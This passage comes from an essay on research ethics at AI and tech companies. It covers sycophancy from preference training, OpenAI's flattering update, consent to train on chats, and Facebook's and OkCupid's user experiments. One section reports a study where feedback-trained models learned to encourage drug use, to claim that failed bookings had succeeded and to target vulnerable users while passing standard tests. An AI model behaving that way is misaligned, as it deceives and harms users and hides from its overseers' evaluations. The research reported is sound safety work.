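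Training increases sycophancy exactly when, among the original model's answers, those that agree with a mistake have a higher average e^(βr) than those that don't. If the original model never agrees with a particular mistake, training can't amplify that agreement. Strong training can increase flattery even when corrections earn more on average, as long as a few flattering answers earn extremely high rewards. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps in favor of agreement were common. They propose subtracting from the reward a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising.

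Other researchers put less of the blame on ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) presents evidence that sycophancy arises mainly in pre-training and in fine-tuning on example responses, before any training on preferences. It also argues against blaming users, since developers choose the training data and tend to benefit when a flattering model keeps people engaged. The evidence on pre-training is mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites one study that found sycophancy in pre-trained models and another that could not reproduce the finding on OpenAI's pre-trained models. It also cites an analysis of a widely used Anthropic dataset of human preferences, which found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose.

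These findings are compatible if early training creates the tendency and ratings strengthen it. In April 2025 OpenAI was updating an existing model, so the sudden change probably came from the later stages of training. But OpenAI, not its users, chose how much their ratings would count.

### Simulated users who reward harm

Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examined what a model would learn if some users gave a thumbs-up to harmful answers, a more extreme version of the problem. The study used simulated users, partly because experiments with real people would have been costly and might have raised ethical issues.

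Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training. In each round it talked with users whose reactions other language models simulated. The researchers sorted the conversations into positive and negative examples, trained the model on them, and repeated the process with the new version. They used four settings:

- **Therapy-style talk.** Users said they wanted to do something destructive, such as take drugs, and rewarded encouragement.
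- **Booking help.** The booking tool failed, but users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and gave better ratings later if they tried it and enjoyed it.
- **Politics.** Users rewarded agreement with their views.

The model began to behave harmfully within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use and violence, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the risks of harmful choices, and agreed with extreme political views.

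The researchers then made only a few of the therapy-style users reward harmful answers. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the model learned to recognize them from background information about their character and encouraged their destructive plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect didn't depend on background text that called these users gullible.

This kind of targeting is hard to detect. When 2% of users rewarded harm, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety examples improved test scores but did little to stop the harmful behavior, even when they made up 75% of the training data. When another model screened out bad conversations, the booking assistant lied less but started talking users out of booking.

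The simulations don't measure how many real people reward harmful answers, or how strongly. The simulated users followed the researchers' prompts, and the advice setting was unrealistic, as Williams and colleagues admitted. OpenAI judged its own A/B test by averages, but the experiment shows that a good average can coexist with serious harm to a small group, and that training can produce this result without anyone intending it.

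*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a later paper, examines real users' thumbs ratings of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. The researchers identified conversations with "disempowerment potential", roughly a risk of weakening a person's control over their own beliefs, values or choices. Users rated these conversations more positively than average. That fits the worry about ratings, but each rating covered a whole conversation, and the researchers could not know how the same users would have rated a less risky one.

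*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) comes closer to a live test of the whole process. The researchers trained two versions of a chatbot to earn "love" reactions, one moderately and one aggressively, and randomly assigned real users to one of these or to the unchanged model, with at least a million prompts for each. Users gave more love reactions when the training put more weight on them. The aggressive version also began ending conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people respond warmly to a goodbye. This study has a stronger claim to be human subjects research than OpenAI's test of which version to ship, because it was a published experiment on how people react to a training method.

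### Minimal risk, multiplied by five million

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI withdrew the update. Suppose, for illustration, that a company tests a new version on 1% of that number, or 5 million people. If the version seriously harms one in every 100,000 of them, it harms 50 people. Nobody knows the real figures for the April test.

A board could reasonably call this minimal risk, no worse than that of daily life, since each user has a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious harm. It would reach the same answer for a study with 50 participants, where the expected number of serious harms is 0.0005, because the definition doesn't account for how many people are exposed. The board could still count all 50 harms expected among 5 million users when it weighed the study's risks against its benefits. But a finding of minimal risk can help justify a waiver of consent, so those users might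 never learn that they had been part of a test.

The risk also varies between users. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that constant validation is most dangerous for people prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5% to 15% of the population. If all 50 harms in the example fall on the most vulnerable 5%, each of those people faces a risk of one in 5,000, twenty times the average. A board that asked only about the typical user would miss this higher risk.

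Defenders of corporate testing, who made their case after Facebook's 2012 emotion experiment, can reasonably reply that launching without a test would expose all 500 million users and seriously harm 5,000 of them instead of 50. On these numbers, a test could prevent 4,950 serious harms, and a rule that discouraged testing would do great damage.

But the test prevents those harms only if it reveals the problem and the company then acts. Counting crises probably wouldn't reveal it, even with 5 million people. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 3,500 people in a group of 5 million. By chance alone, the counts in two identical groups of that size would differ by more than 80 about a third of the time, so an extra 50 cases couldn't be distinguished from chance variation.

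Testing for the flattery itself would be far easier. If a new version flattered users in 20% of its answers instead of 10%, a few hundred answers from each version would show the difference. OpenAI could have run that test before any users saw the model.

### Would a board have caught it?

The April update was probably not human subjects research under the law. The A/B test did intervene in people's environment and collect information about them, since a daily return rate describes a person's habits more than a product's quality. But OpenAI ran the test to choose a version, not to produce generalizable knowledge. Nothing indicates that a federal agency paid for the test either, so the Common Rule wouldn't have applied anyway. Morally, the update resembles research more closely than Cursor's case does, because it changed how a chatbot responded to people's doubts and anger, and the people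 who tried it first had no reason to suspect that it was more likely to tell them they were right.

An ordinary review board probably would have missed the fault. Boards work mainly from what researchers tell them, and OpenAI had no measurements of flattery to submit. It could truthfully have described the change as a modest personality update that had passed its safety tests.

The risk was already known, though. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. A board that included a psychologist, or anyone who had read Williams and colleagues, might have asked how OpenAI would tell a better model from one that was only more pleasing. The company would have had no good answer, and the board could have required it to find one before the test began.

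A board's power to refuse might have been more useful. Some of OpenAI's testers had noticed a problem but couldn't stop the launch, and the executives who could were looking at good metrics. An independent committee has less reason to care about how many users return each day. However, a research board would have had authority over the A/B test but not the release that followed, so it could have protected the users in the test while OpenAI released the same model to everyone else as an ordinary product decision.

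OpenAI has since promised to do some of this itself. It said it would block launches over concerns about a model's behavior even when A/B tests look good, add sycophancy tests to its release process, and in some cases try new models first on users who opt in. But OpenAI was still under commercial pressure to gain users, a goal that an outside board would not have had. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported.

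### The MIT and OpenAI trial

OpenAI had recently worked with a review board on a closely related question, how chatbot use affects people's emotional lives. Its researchers and a team at the MIT Media Lab ran a randomized trial on this in late 2024. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported the results in March 2025, about a month before the update.

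The trial enrolled 2,539 American adults, who agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 completed it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). The instructions for the engaging voice told the model to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating" and to reflect the user's emotions when that felt right. The trial deliberately tested a more emotionally appealing chatbot, but on people who knew they were in a study.

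Western Clinical Group's IRB approved the trial, and the researchers registered their questions in advance. Participants gave explicit informed consent, including for the use of their conversations, and received $100 if they finished. The consent form and every survey listed sources of mental health support. The researchers watched for extreme daily use and found none. OpenAI removed identifying details from the conversations before passing them to MIT.

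By the end of the trial, participants were on average slightly less lonely but also socialized less. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. After accounting for time spent, people who used either voice were less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who used text, but these advantages faded with heavy use.

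Heavier users did worse on all four of the trial's measures: loneliness, socializing, emotional dependence and problematic use. The differences were small. One standard deviation more daily use was associated with 0.10 points more emotional dependence, on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants chose how long to chat beyond the minimum, so heavy use may have been a result of loneliness as much as a cause. About 61% of those who enrolled did not complete the trial, so those who finished may not represent even the people who enrolled.

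### The analysis of everyone else's conversations

OpenAI ran a companion study on its ordinary users. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to search over 3 million conversations for signs such as loneliness, dependence and pet names. They also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for up to three months and received 4,076 responses to an optional pop-up survey. Most heavy users rarely showed these signs, but a small minority showed them in a large share of their conversations.

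The trial had board approval and informed consent, while for the platform conversations Phang and colleagues relied on OpenAI's user data policy and on automation. Classifiers labeled the conversations, no person read them, and the researchers kept only the labels. But they linked those labels to internal user identifiers to follow people over time and compare their conversations with their survey answers.

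If a university team had done this with federal money, it would almost certainly have counted as human subjects research, because it was a systematic study that produced published findings about people and used private information tied to individual accounts. A review board would have had to consider whether to require consent. The board might well have waived consent for the automated analysis, since studying only volunteers could have left out the unusual users who mattered most. OpenAI's staff carried out the platform analysis, while the MIT researchers advised on the survey questions.

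Phang and colleagues wrote that users of the platform should know about, and opt in to, any experiment relating to emotional well-being, which was a major reason they ran a separate trial. Within weeks, OpenAI tested and then released a version of ChatGPT that validated people's doubts and negative emotions, without asking anyone to opt in. OpenAI didn't regard the April test as an experiment on well-being, and in a sense it was right, because the test didn't measure well-being. But this meant that users got less protection because the company was paying less attention to what might happen to them.

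The trial also had little immediate effect on the product. It gave OpenAI's safety researchers the idea of nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, they were unsure how hard to push the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed. OpenAI took up the idea only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. Board approval had protected the trial's 981 participants, but it gave nobody the power to act on the findings.

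### Paying outsiders to study teenagers

OpenAI now pays outside researchers to study similar questions. In December 2025 it offered up to $2 million for research on AI and mental health, and its *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) reports more than 1,000 applications. In Tech Policy Press' *Beware of OpenAI's Grantwashing on AI Harms*, scientists in the field complained that the grants were far too small for serious public health research, which needs large samples and a series of studies.

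On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) announced the next program, a larger one that offered $5 million, with up to $1 million per project, for studies of how generative AI affects people aged 13 to 17. Applicants whose research involves minors must explain which ethics board or independent process will review it and how they will obtain informed consent, the teenagers' own agreement and, where appropriate, parental consent. They must also plan how to respond if a participant discloses harm or imminent risk.

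OpenAI keeps considerable control over the program. Its internal experts and advisers choose the projects, and they may favor research involving ChatGPT. Researchers must send the company a final report. OpenAI strongly encourages them to publish their findings but doesn't require it, so they could leave an unwelcome result unpublished. However, one selection criterion is whether a project can produce trustworthy findings even if they are unfavorable to AI companies.

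*The Experiment Already Running* (SmarterArticles, 2026) criticized OpenAI for launching ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, three weeks before it asked for research. It added that OpenAI would choose the projects by mid-November and wanted an update in the first quarter of 2027, which leaves little time for ethics review and data collection. OpenAI asks for early findings only "where appropriate", so a longer study is still possible. The criticism that the launch came before the call for research is harder to answer. A psychologist who wants a grant to study a few hundred teenagers must first explain who will review the study's ethics, while OpenAI could release the product to teenagers everywhere without asking an ethics board.

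## Anthropic's 2025 change of terms and whether a training setting is informed consent

AI companies that study or train on their users' conversations usually cite their terms and settings as permission. OpenAI relied on its user data policy when its researchers ran classifiers over 3 million ChatGPT conversations. In 2025 Anthropic asked its users more directly. It showed people with consumer accounts a screen about training and eventually required them to answer. If a setting can amount to informed consent, Anthropic's is a good candidate.

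### What the pop-up asked

Under an earlier version of its *Privacy Policy*, Anthropic trained on a chat only if the user opted in or reported it, or if it was flagged for safety review. On August 28, 2025, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced that the company would also train on new and resumed chats if users allowed it. The change applied to Free, Pro and Max plans, including coding sessions on those accounts. It did not apply to business, government and education accounts, or to developers who build their own products on Claude.

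New users chose at sign-up whether to allow training, and existing users got a pop-up. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent*, the pop-up had a large black "Accept" button, a small training toggle that was already on, and a faint "Not now" button. A dark pattern is a design that steers people toward a choice they might not otherwise make. To accept the new terms but refuse training, a user had to notice the toggle and turn it off before pressing "Accept".

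Anthropic initially let users postpone the decision until September 28, as MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025) reported, and later extended the deadline to October 8. After that, users had to choose before they could continue using Claude. If they allowed training, Anthropic would keep their chats for five years instead of 30 days.

Even when the toggle is off, Anthropic still trains on chats flagged for safety review and chats the user rates, according to its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025). After a single thumbs-down, Anthropic can keep the whole conversation for up to five years. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the company separates this feedback from the user's ID and may use it to "study user behavior" as well as to train models. Incognito chats stay out of training even when the toggle is on.

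Anthropic has described the same training toggle in two ways. Its terms allow training "unless you opt out", while its *Model Training Notice* refers to users who have "opted into" it. Each description is partly right, because Anthropic required everyone to make a choice but preset the toggle to allow training.

Anthropic has since revised its privacy policy. Its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026) lists two minor changes in January 2026 and a larger set that took effect on July 8. The July changes include a description of the data Anthropic collects from people who choose to join its studies, surveys or interviews. According to ConductAtlas's comparison of the two 2026 versions, Anthropic also now lists research on topics such as the societal impacts of AI among its uses of personal data, and may publish de-identified findings.

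That kind of research looks much more like a search for generalizable knowledge than improving Claude's coding does. But the policy's opt-out sentence covers only training and improving models, so the toggle may not apply to the use of chats that most resembles human subjects research.

### The same default at six companies

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They collected 28 documents, mostly as of May 2025, including help pages and notices inside the chatbots. They marked by hand each passage about a topic on their list, such as retention or children's data, and a second team member reviewed each person's work. They drew the list mainly from California's privacy law.

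King and colleagues concluded that all six companies appear to train on consumers' chats by default, including Anthropic under its announced change. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies didn't mention AI training, so they relied on a notice in its chatbot. They also found that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI keep at least some chats indefinitely. Only Microsoft described removing specific kinds of personal information, such as names and phone numbers, from chats before training.

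The study's finding on children is less certain. King and colleagues wrote that four of the six companies appear to train on children's chats. Google, one of the four, did so only if teenagers opted in. The other three, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, didn't explain how they treated teenagers' chats, and the researchers inferred that they handled them like anyone else's. The researchers also contradicted themselves about Amazon, writing that it accepts users from age 13 but marking "No" for teenage accounts in their summary table. Microsoft excluded users under 18 from training, and Anthropic didn't accept them, though it didn't check ages at sign-up.

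A study of policies can show only what companies reserve the right to do. Many of the documents state that a company "may" train on chats, and King and colleagues generally took this to mean that it does.

OpenAI still trains on consumers' chats unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026). Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) ties training to a setting called Keep Activity, and King and colleagues counted Google among the companies that train by default. The entries below for Meta and for OpenAI's retention come from King and colleagues' study and date from May 2025.

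| Company | How a consumer can refuse training | How long the company keeps chats |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Turn off a privacy setting, or use incognito chats | Five years with training on, 30 days with it off |
| OpenAI | Turn off a setting, or use temporary chats | Indefinitely for at least some chats |
| Google | Turn off Keep Activity, or use temporary chats | 18 months by default, up to three years if a human reviewer has seen them |
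| Meta | No clear way | No stated limit |

Business customers generally get the opposite default. OpenAI, for example, doesn't train on their content unless they opt in, even if they have their own lawyers. A person using ChatGPT at home has to find out how to opt out.

### How close the setting comes to consent

The Belmont Report divides informed consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. The Common Rule adds that people must be able to stop taking part at any time without penalty.

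Anthropic informed users fairly well. It explained which chats it would use, for what purpose and how long it would keep them, whereas King and colleagues had to read six documents to work out OpenAI's practices. In its announcement, Anthropic promised better models and more accurate detection of harmful content but didn't describe any risks. A research consent form has to describe foreseeable risks, which here would include a breach of five years of stored conversations, or a model repeating a personal detail from its training data.

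A board would also reject the clause in Anthropic's terms that limits its total liability, including for negligence, to $100 or six months of the user's fees, whichever is greater. Such clauses are ordinary in consumer software, but the Common Rule forbids consent forms that release, or appear to release, researchers from liability for negligence.

Comprehension is harder to judge. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the usage rules of five AI companies and found them inconsistent and often vague. They also cite earlier research showing that people rarely read such terms, and that privacy policies have become longer and harder to read over the past two decades. King and colleagues cite an estimate that reading the privacy policies one encounters would take hundreds of hours. A short pop-up is a sensible response to this problem, and university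 consent forms can be long and hard to read too. But the pop-up only helps people who stop to read it. (Davidson and colleagues had ethics approval from the University of Bath for their study, which consisted of reading terms that the companies had published online.)

The companies' strongest argument is that users consent voluntarily. Anthropic gave existing users about six weeks to decide and lets them change their choice at any time. Users can refuse training and keep using Claude, though they must leave if they reject the terms as a whole. Critics who say that people depend on these services too much to refuse have a stronger case against Meta, where King and colleagues found no clear way to opt out.

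Critics can still object to the default. King and colleagues point to behavioral research showing that most people leave defaults alone. They also criticize the label on OpenAI's setting, "Improve the model for everyone", for making refusal feel selfish. In *Jen King's Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on Energy and Commerce* (2025), King repeated the recommendation that companies not opt users in automatically.

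A company could measure the effect of its default setting by showing half of its new users a training toggle that starts on and the other half one that starts off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 85% of the first group and 25% of the second allow training. Then about 25% of users want to share their chats enough to turn the toggle on, and 15% object enough to turn it off. The other 60% keep whichever setting the company chose. It would be hard to call them informed volunteers, though many of them may not care.

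The companies can reply that an opt-in default would give them less data from a less typical group of people, and so make models worse for everybody else. Microsoft, for instance, argues that more varied conversations help its chatbot serve different languages and regions. That is plausible, and Cursor's A/B tests are modest evidence that learning from users improves a product. But Anthropic built its earlier Claude models without training on consumers' chats by default, so the data is useful rather than essential.

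In Europe, the companies don't necessarily claim to have consent. EU privacy law allows other grounds for using personal data, including a company's "legitimate interests", as long as people's rights don't outweigh them. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, noted that Anthropic invoked this ground. Google also invokes it for improving its models with chats, and relies on consent only for certain features and for training on audio and live recordings. The Decoder argued that Anthropic's pop-up clearly fails the European standard because a box ticked in advance doesn't count as valid consent under EU privacy law. But if the companies are right about the law, the legality of using the data in Europe depends on the strength of their interest rather than the clarity of the pop-up.

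A US university team might not need consent to train a model on old chats without identifiers. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?* explains that the company separates chats from user IDs before using them. If this removes the identifiers, Anthropic offers its users a choice that a university team might not have to offer. However, a long conversation about someone's job, illness and family can identify them without a name, and King and colleagues doubt companies can fully anonymize chats.

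### What a user can't take back

Turning off Anthropic's training toggle stops the company from using a user's new chats for training and their stored chats in future training runs. But according to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, the user's data stays in models already trained and in any training already under way. Someone who allowed training in October 2025 and changed their mind in March 2026 could have five months of chats in a model that people go on using for years.

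Deleting a stored chat is easy, but removing its effect on a model is hard, because each training step starts from the weights that earlier steps produced. In a toy model with a single weight that starts at 0, each training example might move the weight halfway toward the example's value. An example with a value of 10 would move the weight from 0 to 5, and one with a value of 4 would then move it from 5 to 4.5.

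If the person who supplied the 10 now withdraws, subtracting the 5 that their example added to the weight gives −0.5, but a model that had never seen the example would be at 2. The subtraction fails because the second step depended on the first. The surest way to get to 2 is to start again without the 10. For a large language model, that could mean repeating a very expensive training run for one withdrawal. Researchers are working on cheaper, approximate methods, known as machine unlearning.

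King and colleagues cite three cases in which the Federal Trade Commission took the more drastic step of making companies delete their algorithms along with the personal data used to build them. None of these companies was a major developer of language models.

Most people probably lose little when a chat stays in a model, since one conversation among billions has almost no effect on the model's behavior. The risk is greater for someone whose chat contained an unusual personal detail, because language models sometimes memorize parts of their training data and repeat them.

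Withdrawal is also limited in ordinary research, where federal guidance generally lets researchers keep and analyze the data they collected before a participant left. So incomplete withdrawal alone doesn't disqualify a training setting as consent. But people should learn about that limit before they agree, and the natural place to tell them is next to the toggle, not only on a help page about changing the setting.

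### Agreeing to share data is not agreeing to be tested on

The training setting determines what a company may do with a conversation afterward, but not which version of the model the user talks to. Anthropic's terms let it modify its services at any time without notice, and OpenAI's opt-out likewise covers only training. A ChatGPT user who had turned training off could still have been in the April 2025 A/B test of the flattering version.

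For many users, being in the test was probably a greater risk than having their data used for training. ChatGPT's flattery could harm people who talked to the new version even if OpenAI never trained on their conversations. A programmer could lose time to a fault in Composer without contributing data to the next update.

Under federal research rules, a university team would often need less permission to train on old chats than to give people an untested chatbot. AI companies typically do the reverse, giving users a setting to control training but none to control tests. Users learn very little about being in an experiment from a clause that lets a company change its product, though companies could argue that accepting the terms covers both training and tests, much as Facebook relied on its data policy after its 2012 emotion experiment.

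Companies could ask for consent to tests separately from training. Anthropic already has a Trusted Tester Program that people explicitly join, and participation in its studies and interviews is optional. A review board could ask for a second setting, off by default, for tests that change how a model gives advice or responds to distress. Users who left it off would get the current released version. Requiring the same consent for minor changes, such as a new button color, would make little sense because people who constantly see permission requests soon stop reading them.

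## Facebook's 2012 emotion experiment and the dispute over corporate testing

Long before ChatGPT existed, Facebook tested changes on its users without telling them, and one of those tests set off a dispute that still shapes how people think about the practice. In June 2014, a Facebook data scientist and two researchers from Cornell University published the results of an experiment on the news feeds of 689,003 people. None had agreed to take part, unless accepting Facebook's data policy counts as agreement.

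### What Facebook held back and what it measured

Facebook users see most of what their friends post in the News Feed. Friends usually post more than anyone can read, so Facebook uses ranking software to select what to show. For one week, January 11–18, 2012, Facebook altered that selection for randomly selected people who used the site in English.

Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion through Social Networks*, tested whether emotions spread between people who have no direct contact. They reported two parallel experiments. In one, Facebook held back some posts that contained positive words from users' feeds, and in the other, some posts that contained negative words. Software sorted the posts by looking for words on a standard list, so no researcher read them. Each time a user loaded the feed, every post of the relevant kind had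 a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user's ID number. The post stayed on the friend's own page and might show up in the feed on another visit.

Each experiment had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random. Positive words appeared in 46.8% of posts, so a user with a 10% chance of missing each positive post would miss about 4.68% of all posts. A matching control user would miss the same share. This control was needed to separate the effect of seeing fewer positive posts from the effect of seeing fewer posts overall.

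The researchers then counted the positive and negative words in people's own status updates that week. About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted at least once. Compared with the control groups, the shares of emotional words changed as follows:

| Posts that Facebook held back | Positive words | Negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | down 0.1 percentage points | up 0.04 points |
| Negative | up 0.06 points | down 0.07 points |

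These changes are tiny. A fall of 0.1 percentage points is one fewer positive word in every 1,000. The participants wrote about 122 million words in total, or roughly 200 each, so the fall amounts to about one positive word for every five people. The largest effects were 0.02 standard deviations. If people's scores followed a bell curve, there would be about a 50.6% chance that a random person from the control group used a larger share of positive words than a random person who saw fewer positive posts. With no effect, the chance would be 50%.

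It isn't certain that the experiment changed anyone's mood. Someone whose friends all seem to be having a bad week might hold back a cheerful post out of tact. *In defense of Facebook* (Yarkoni, 2014) argues that with effects this small, whether users felt different should remain an open question.

Kramer and colleagues anticipated the objection that such effects are trivial. They calculated that at Facebook's scale in early 2013, even their smallest effect would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day, and they suggested that this could matter for public health. But if very small emotional effects are important when Facebook's ranking causes them, they are also important when researchers cause them on purpose.

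The average also doesn't show how the effect was distributed. One missing word per five people could mean that everyone felt imperceptibly worse, or that a few people felt a lot worse. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they counted words and didn't check on anyone. They didn't screen participants for depression, and Facebook later acknowledged that some may have been minors.

### How the study got past Cornell's board

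Jeffrey Hancock was a Cornell professor and Jamie Guillory was a graduate student there when the experiment ran, so Cornell's IRB was the obvious body to review it. The board concluded that Hancock wasn't directly engaged in human research and that no Cornell review was needed, so it never judged whether the experiment was acceptable. Its reasons appear in *Parsing The Facebook Study’s Authorship and Review* (2014), a collection of statements on The Laboratorium, the blog of James Grimmelmann, then a law professor at the University of Maryland. According to Cornell, Facebook had conducted the research independently, and Hancock had access only to results, never to user data.

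Susan Fiske, the Princeton psychologist who edited the paper for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), had a different impression. In emails to reporters, she recalled the researchers saying that Cornell's board had approved the study because it used a "pre-existing dataset". On this account, Facebook filters feeds all the time, as its user agreement allows, and the researchers were only analyzing data it had already collected. Fiske had ethical worries about the study too, but decided that the journal shouldn't second-guess the board.

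There is nothing wrong with using a pre-existing dataset, and the Common Rule exempts much of this research. But the paper lists all three authors as having designed the research, and Cornell acknowledged that its researchers took part in "initial discussions". If those discussions came before January 2012, the Cornell researchers helped plan an intervention on hundreds of thousands of people and left Facebook to carry it out.

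Grimmelmann (2015), in *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, calls this "IRB laundering," in which a regulated institution avoids both review and consent by handing enough of the work to an unregulated one. Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether insults make teenagers spend longer online. Under Cornell's reasoning, the psychologist could help design the test, ask a games company to deliver the insults, and receive a table of averages without a board looking at the plan. The loophole that Kaushik and colleagues found in crowdsourced research separates data collection from analysis in time, whereas this one splits them between two institutions.

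Cornell may not have broken any promise, however. Grimmelmann at first believed the university had committed to apply the Common Rule to all its research, whoever paid for it. He corrected this in an update to The Laboratorium's *Three Letters About the Facebook Study* (2014), noting that Cornell's most recent agreement with the government covered only federally funded work.

The remaining check was the journal, PNAS, which required approval from the authors' review board and a statement that all participants had given informed consent. For consent, the paper relied on Facebook's Data Use Policy, which every user accepts on joining. The January 2012 version covered what Facebook might do with users' information, but didn't mention changing what they saw in order to study their reactions. It didn't mention research at all, although a later version did. Anthropic at least asked people a question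 in its training pop-up, though the pop-up had faults.

About a month after publication, PNAS attached a warning to the paper. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, editor-in-chief Verma wrote that obtaining consent and letting people opt out are best practices in most instances under the Common Rule. As a private company, Facebook didn't have to follow that rule, and the rule didn't prevent the Cornell researchers from using its data. Verma still called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook's methods might not have been fully consistent with the principles of consent and opting out. The journal didn't retract the paper.

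Retraction Watch, a blog that follows corrections in science, found the notice hard to parse. It seemed to mean that the researchers hadn't done everything the journal required, but the journal had let them publish anyway. The journal's policy had no effect until the public outcry.

### OkCupid's false match scores

During that outcry, the dating site OkCupid announced that it experimented on people too. In a post titled *We Experiment On Human Beings!*, co-founder Rudder (2014) told readers that anyone who uses the internet is the subject of hundreds of experiments at any given time, because "That's how websites work."

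Some of OkCupid's experiments were mild. The company once removed all photos from the site for seven hours. In another test, it hid the text of some profiles and found from people's ratings that the text accounted for less than 10% of the impression a profile made. The most controversial test involved the match percentage, OkCupid's estimate of how compatible two people are. The company knew that pairs with high percentages had longer conversations, but perhaps only because OkCupid had told them they were compatible.

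OkCupid told pairs with a true match of 30% that their match was 90%. These users sent more first messages than they would have otherwise, and they were more likely to exchange four messages, which OkCupid counted as a real conversation. OkCupid also told some good matches that they were bad ones. Pairs did best when they were a good match and were told so, but Rudder concluded that the "mere myth of compatibility" worked just as well as the truth. After the experiment, OkCupid gave the users their correct percentages.

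This resembles a placebo test in medicine, except that patients in a drug trial know they may be getting a placebo. It was also a direct lie about the service people had come for. Four messages are a small burden, but some people may have gone on dates they would have skipped or passed over someone they would have liked, and a correction afterward doesn't undo either.

OkCupid could have answered much of its question without lying by hiding the match percentage from a random half of pairs. Comparing good and bad matches in that half would have shown whether the algorithm predicts anything on its own, and comparing good matches with and without a visible score would have shown how much the score adds. This design wouldn't show how a false score affects a bad match, but that question is more about human suggestibility than about how to run a dating site.

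### Grimmelmann's case and the Maryland law

Grimmelmann argues that both experiments were research on human subjects and should have had consent and review. The first claim is fairly easy to defend for Facebook, whose study manipulated people's environment, measured their behavior, tested a theory from psychology and appeared in a scientific journal. It is a much clearer case than Cursor's training loop or the test of ChatGPT's flattering update. OkCupid's experiment is less clear than Facebook's because the company was checking whether its own product worked, although Rudder presented the results as lessons about people in general.

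AcaWiki's *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, a summary of Grimmelmann's article, faults Facebook and OkCupid on consent because users could not opt out of the experiments and many never learned that they had been subjects. It also faults both companies on debriefing, which means explaining an experiment to participants afterward. This is unfair to OkCupid, which did at least tell people their real scores.

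Since the Common Rule doesn't bind companies that pay for their own research, Grimmelmann looked for other laws that might. He and Leslie Meltzer Henry, a colleague at the University of Maryland, urged the Federal Trade Commission to treat secret research on users as a possible deceptive trade practice, arguing that a reasonable consumer would want to know about it before choosing a service. They then found a more direct legal basis in Maryland state law.

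A law Maryland passed in 2002 forbids anyone to conduct research using a human subject except in accordance with the federal regulations. According to FindLaw's *Maryland Code, Health-General*, which gives the text as of January 2025, this applies even to research the federal regulations would not otherwise cover, so a company isn't exempt because it pays for its own study. In September 2014 Grimmelmann and Henry sent the state's attorney general, Douglas Gansler, a ten-page letter accusing Facebook and OkCupid of "blatant violation". MediaPost's *Law Profs Say Facebook, OkCupid's Secret Experiments Violate Maryland Law* reported that they wanted a court order to stop both companies from experimenting on users without informed consent.

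The letter also relied on an unusual provision of the law that lets anyone request the minutes of a review board's meetings. Grimmelmann had asked both companies for their minutes. Facebook refused and OkCupid didn't answer, which he took as an admission that neither had a board.

Facebook denied that the law applied to research "conducted under these circumstances", according to CBS News' *Md. To Review OKCupid, Facebook Consumer Studies*. Its spokesman didn't elaborate, but the company had at least two possible arguments. One is that the Maryland Attorney General's summary describes the law as covering research conducted in Maryland, and Facebook could say that it had conducted the experiment from California. Grimmelmann would presumably answer that researchers who manipulate the feed of someone in Baltimore are doing research in Maryland.

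The other argument is about the meaning of "research". FindLaw's *Maryland Code, Health-General § 13-2001* shows that the state uses the federal definition, which covers only investigations that aim at generalizable knowledge. This wouldn't have helped Facebook much, because it had published its findings as a contribution to psychology. But it means that the Maryland law probably doesn't apply to most A/B tests, even if it applies to every company. A company can also partly control its legal exposure by not publishing its results, and Facebook might never have faced a complaint if it had kept the experiment secret.

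Maryland law also allows exceptions to the informed consent that the professors demanded, because the state adopted the federal rules as a whole, including the exemptions and the waiver of consent. Facebook could have asked an independent IRB for a waiver on the same grounds as in the warm-tone example. The board might have agreed, perhaps on the condition that Facebook exclude minors, lower the 90% maximum and tell people afterward.

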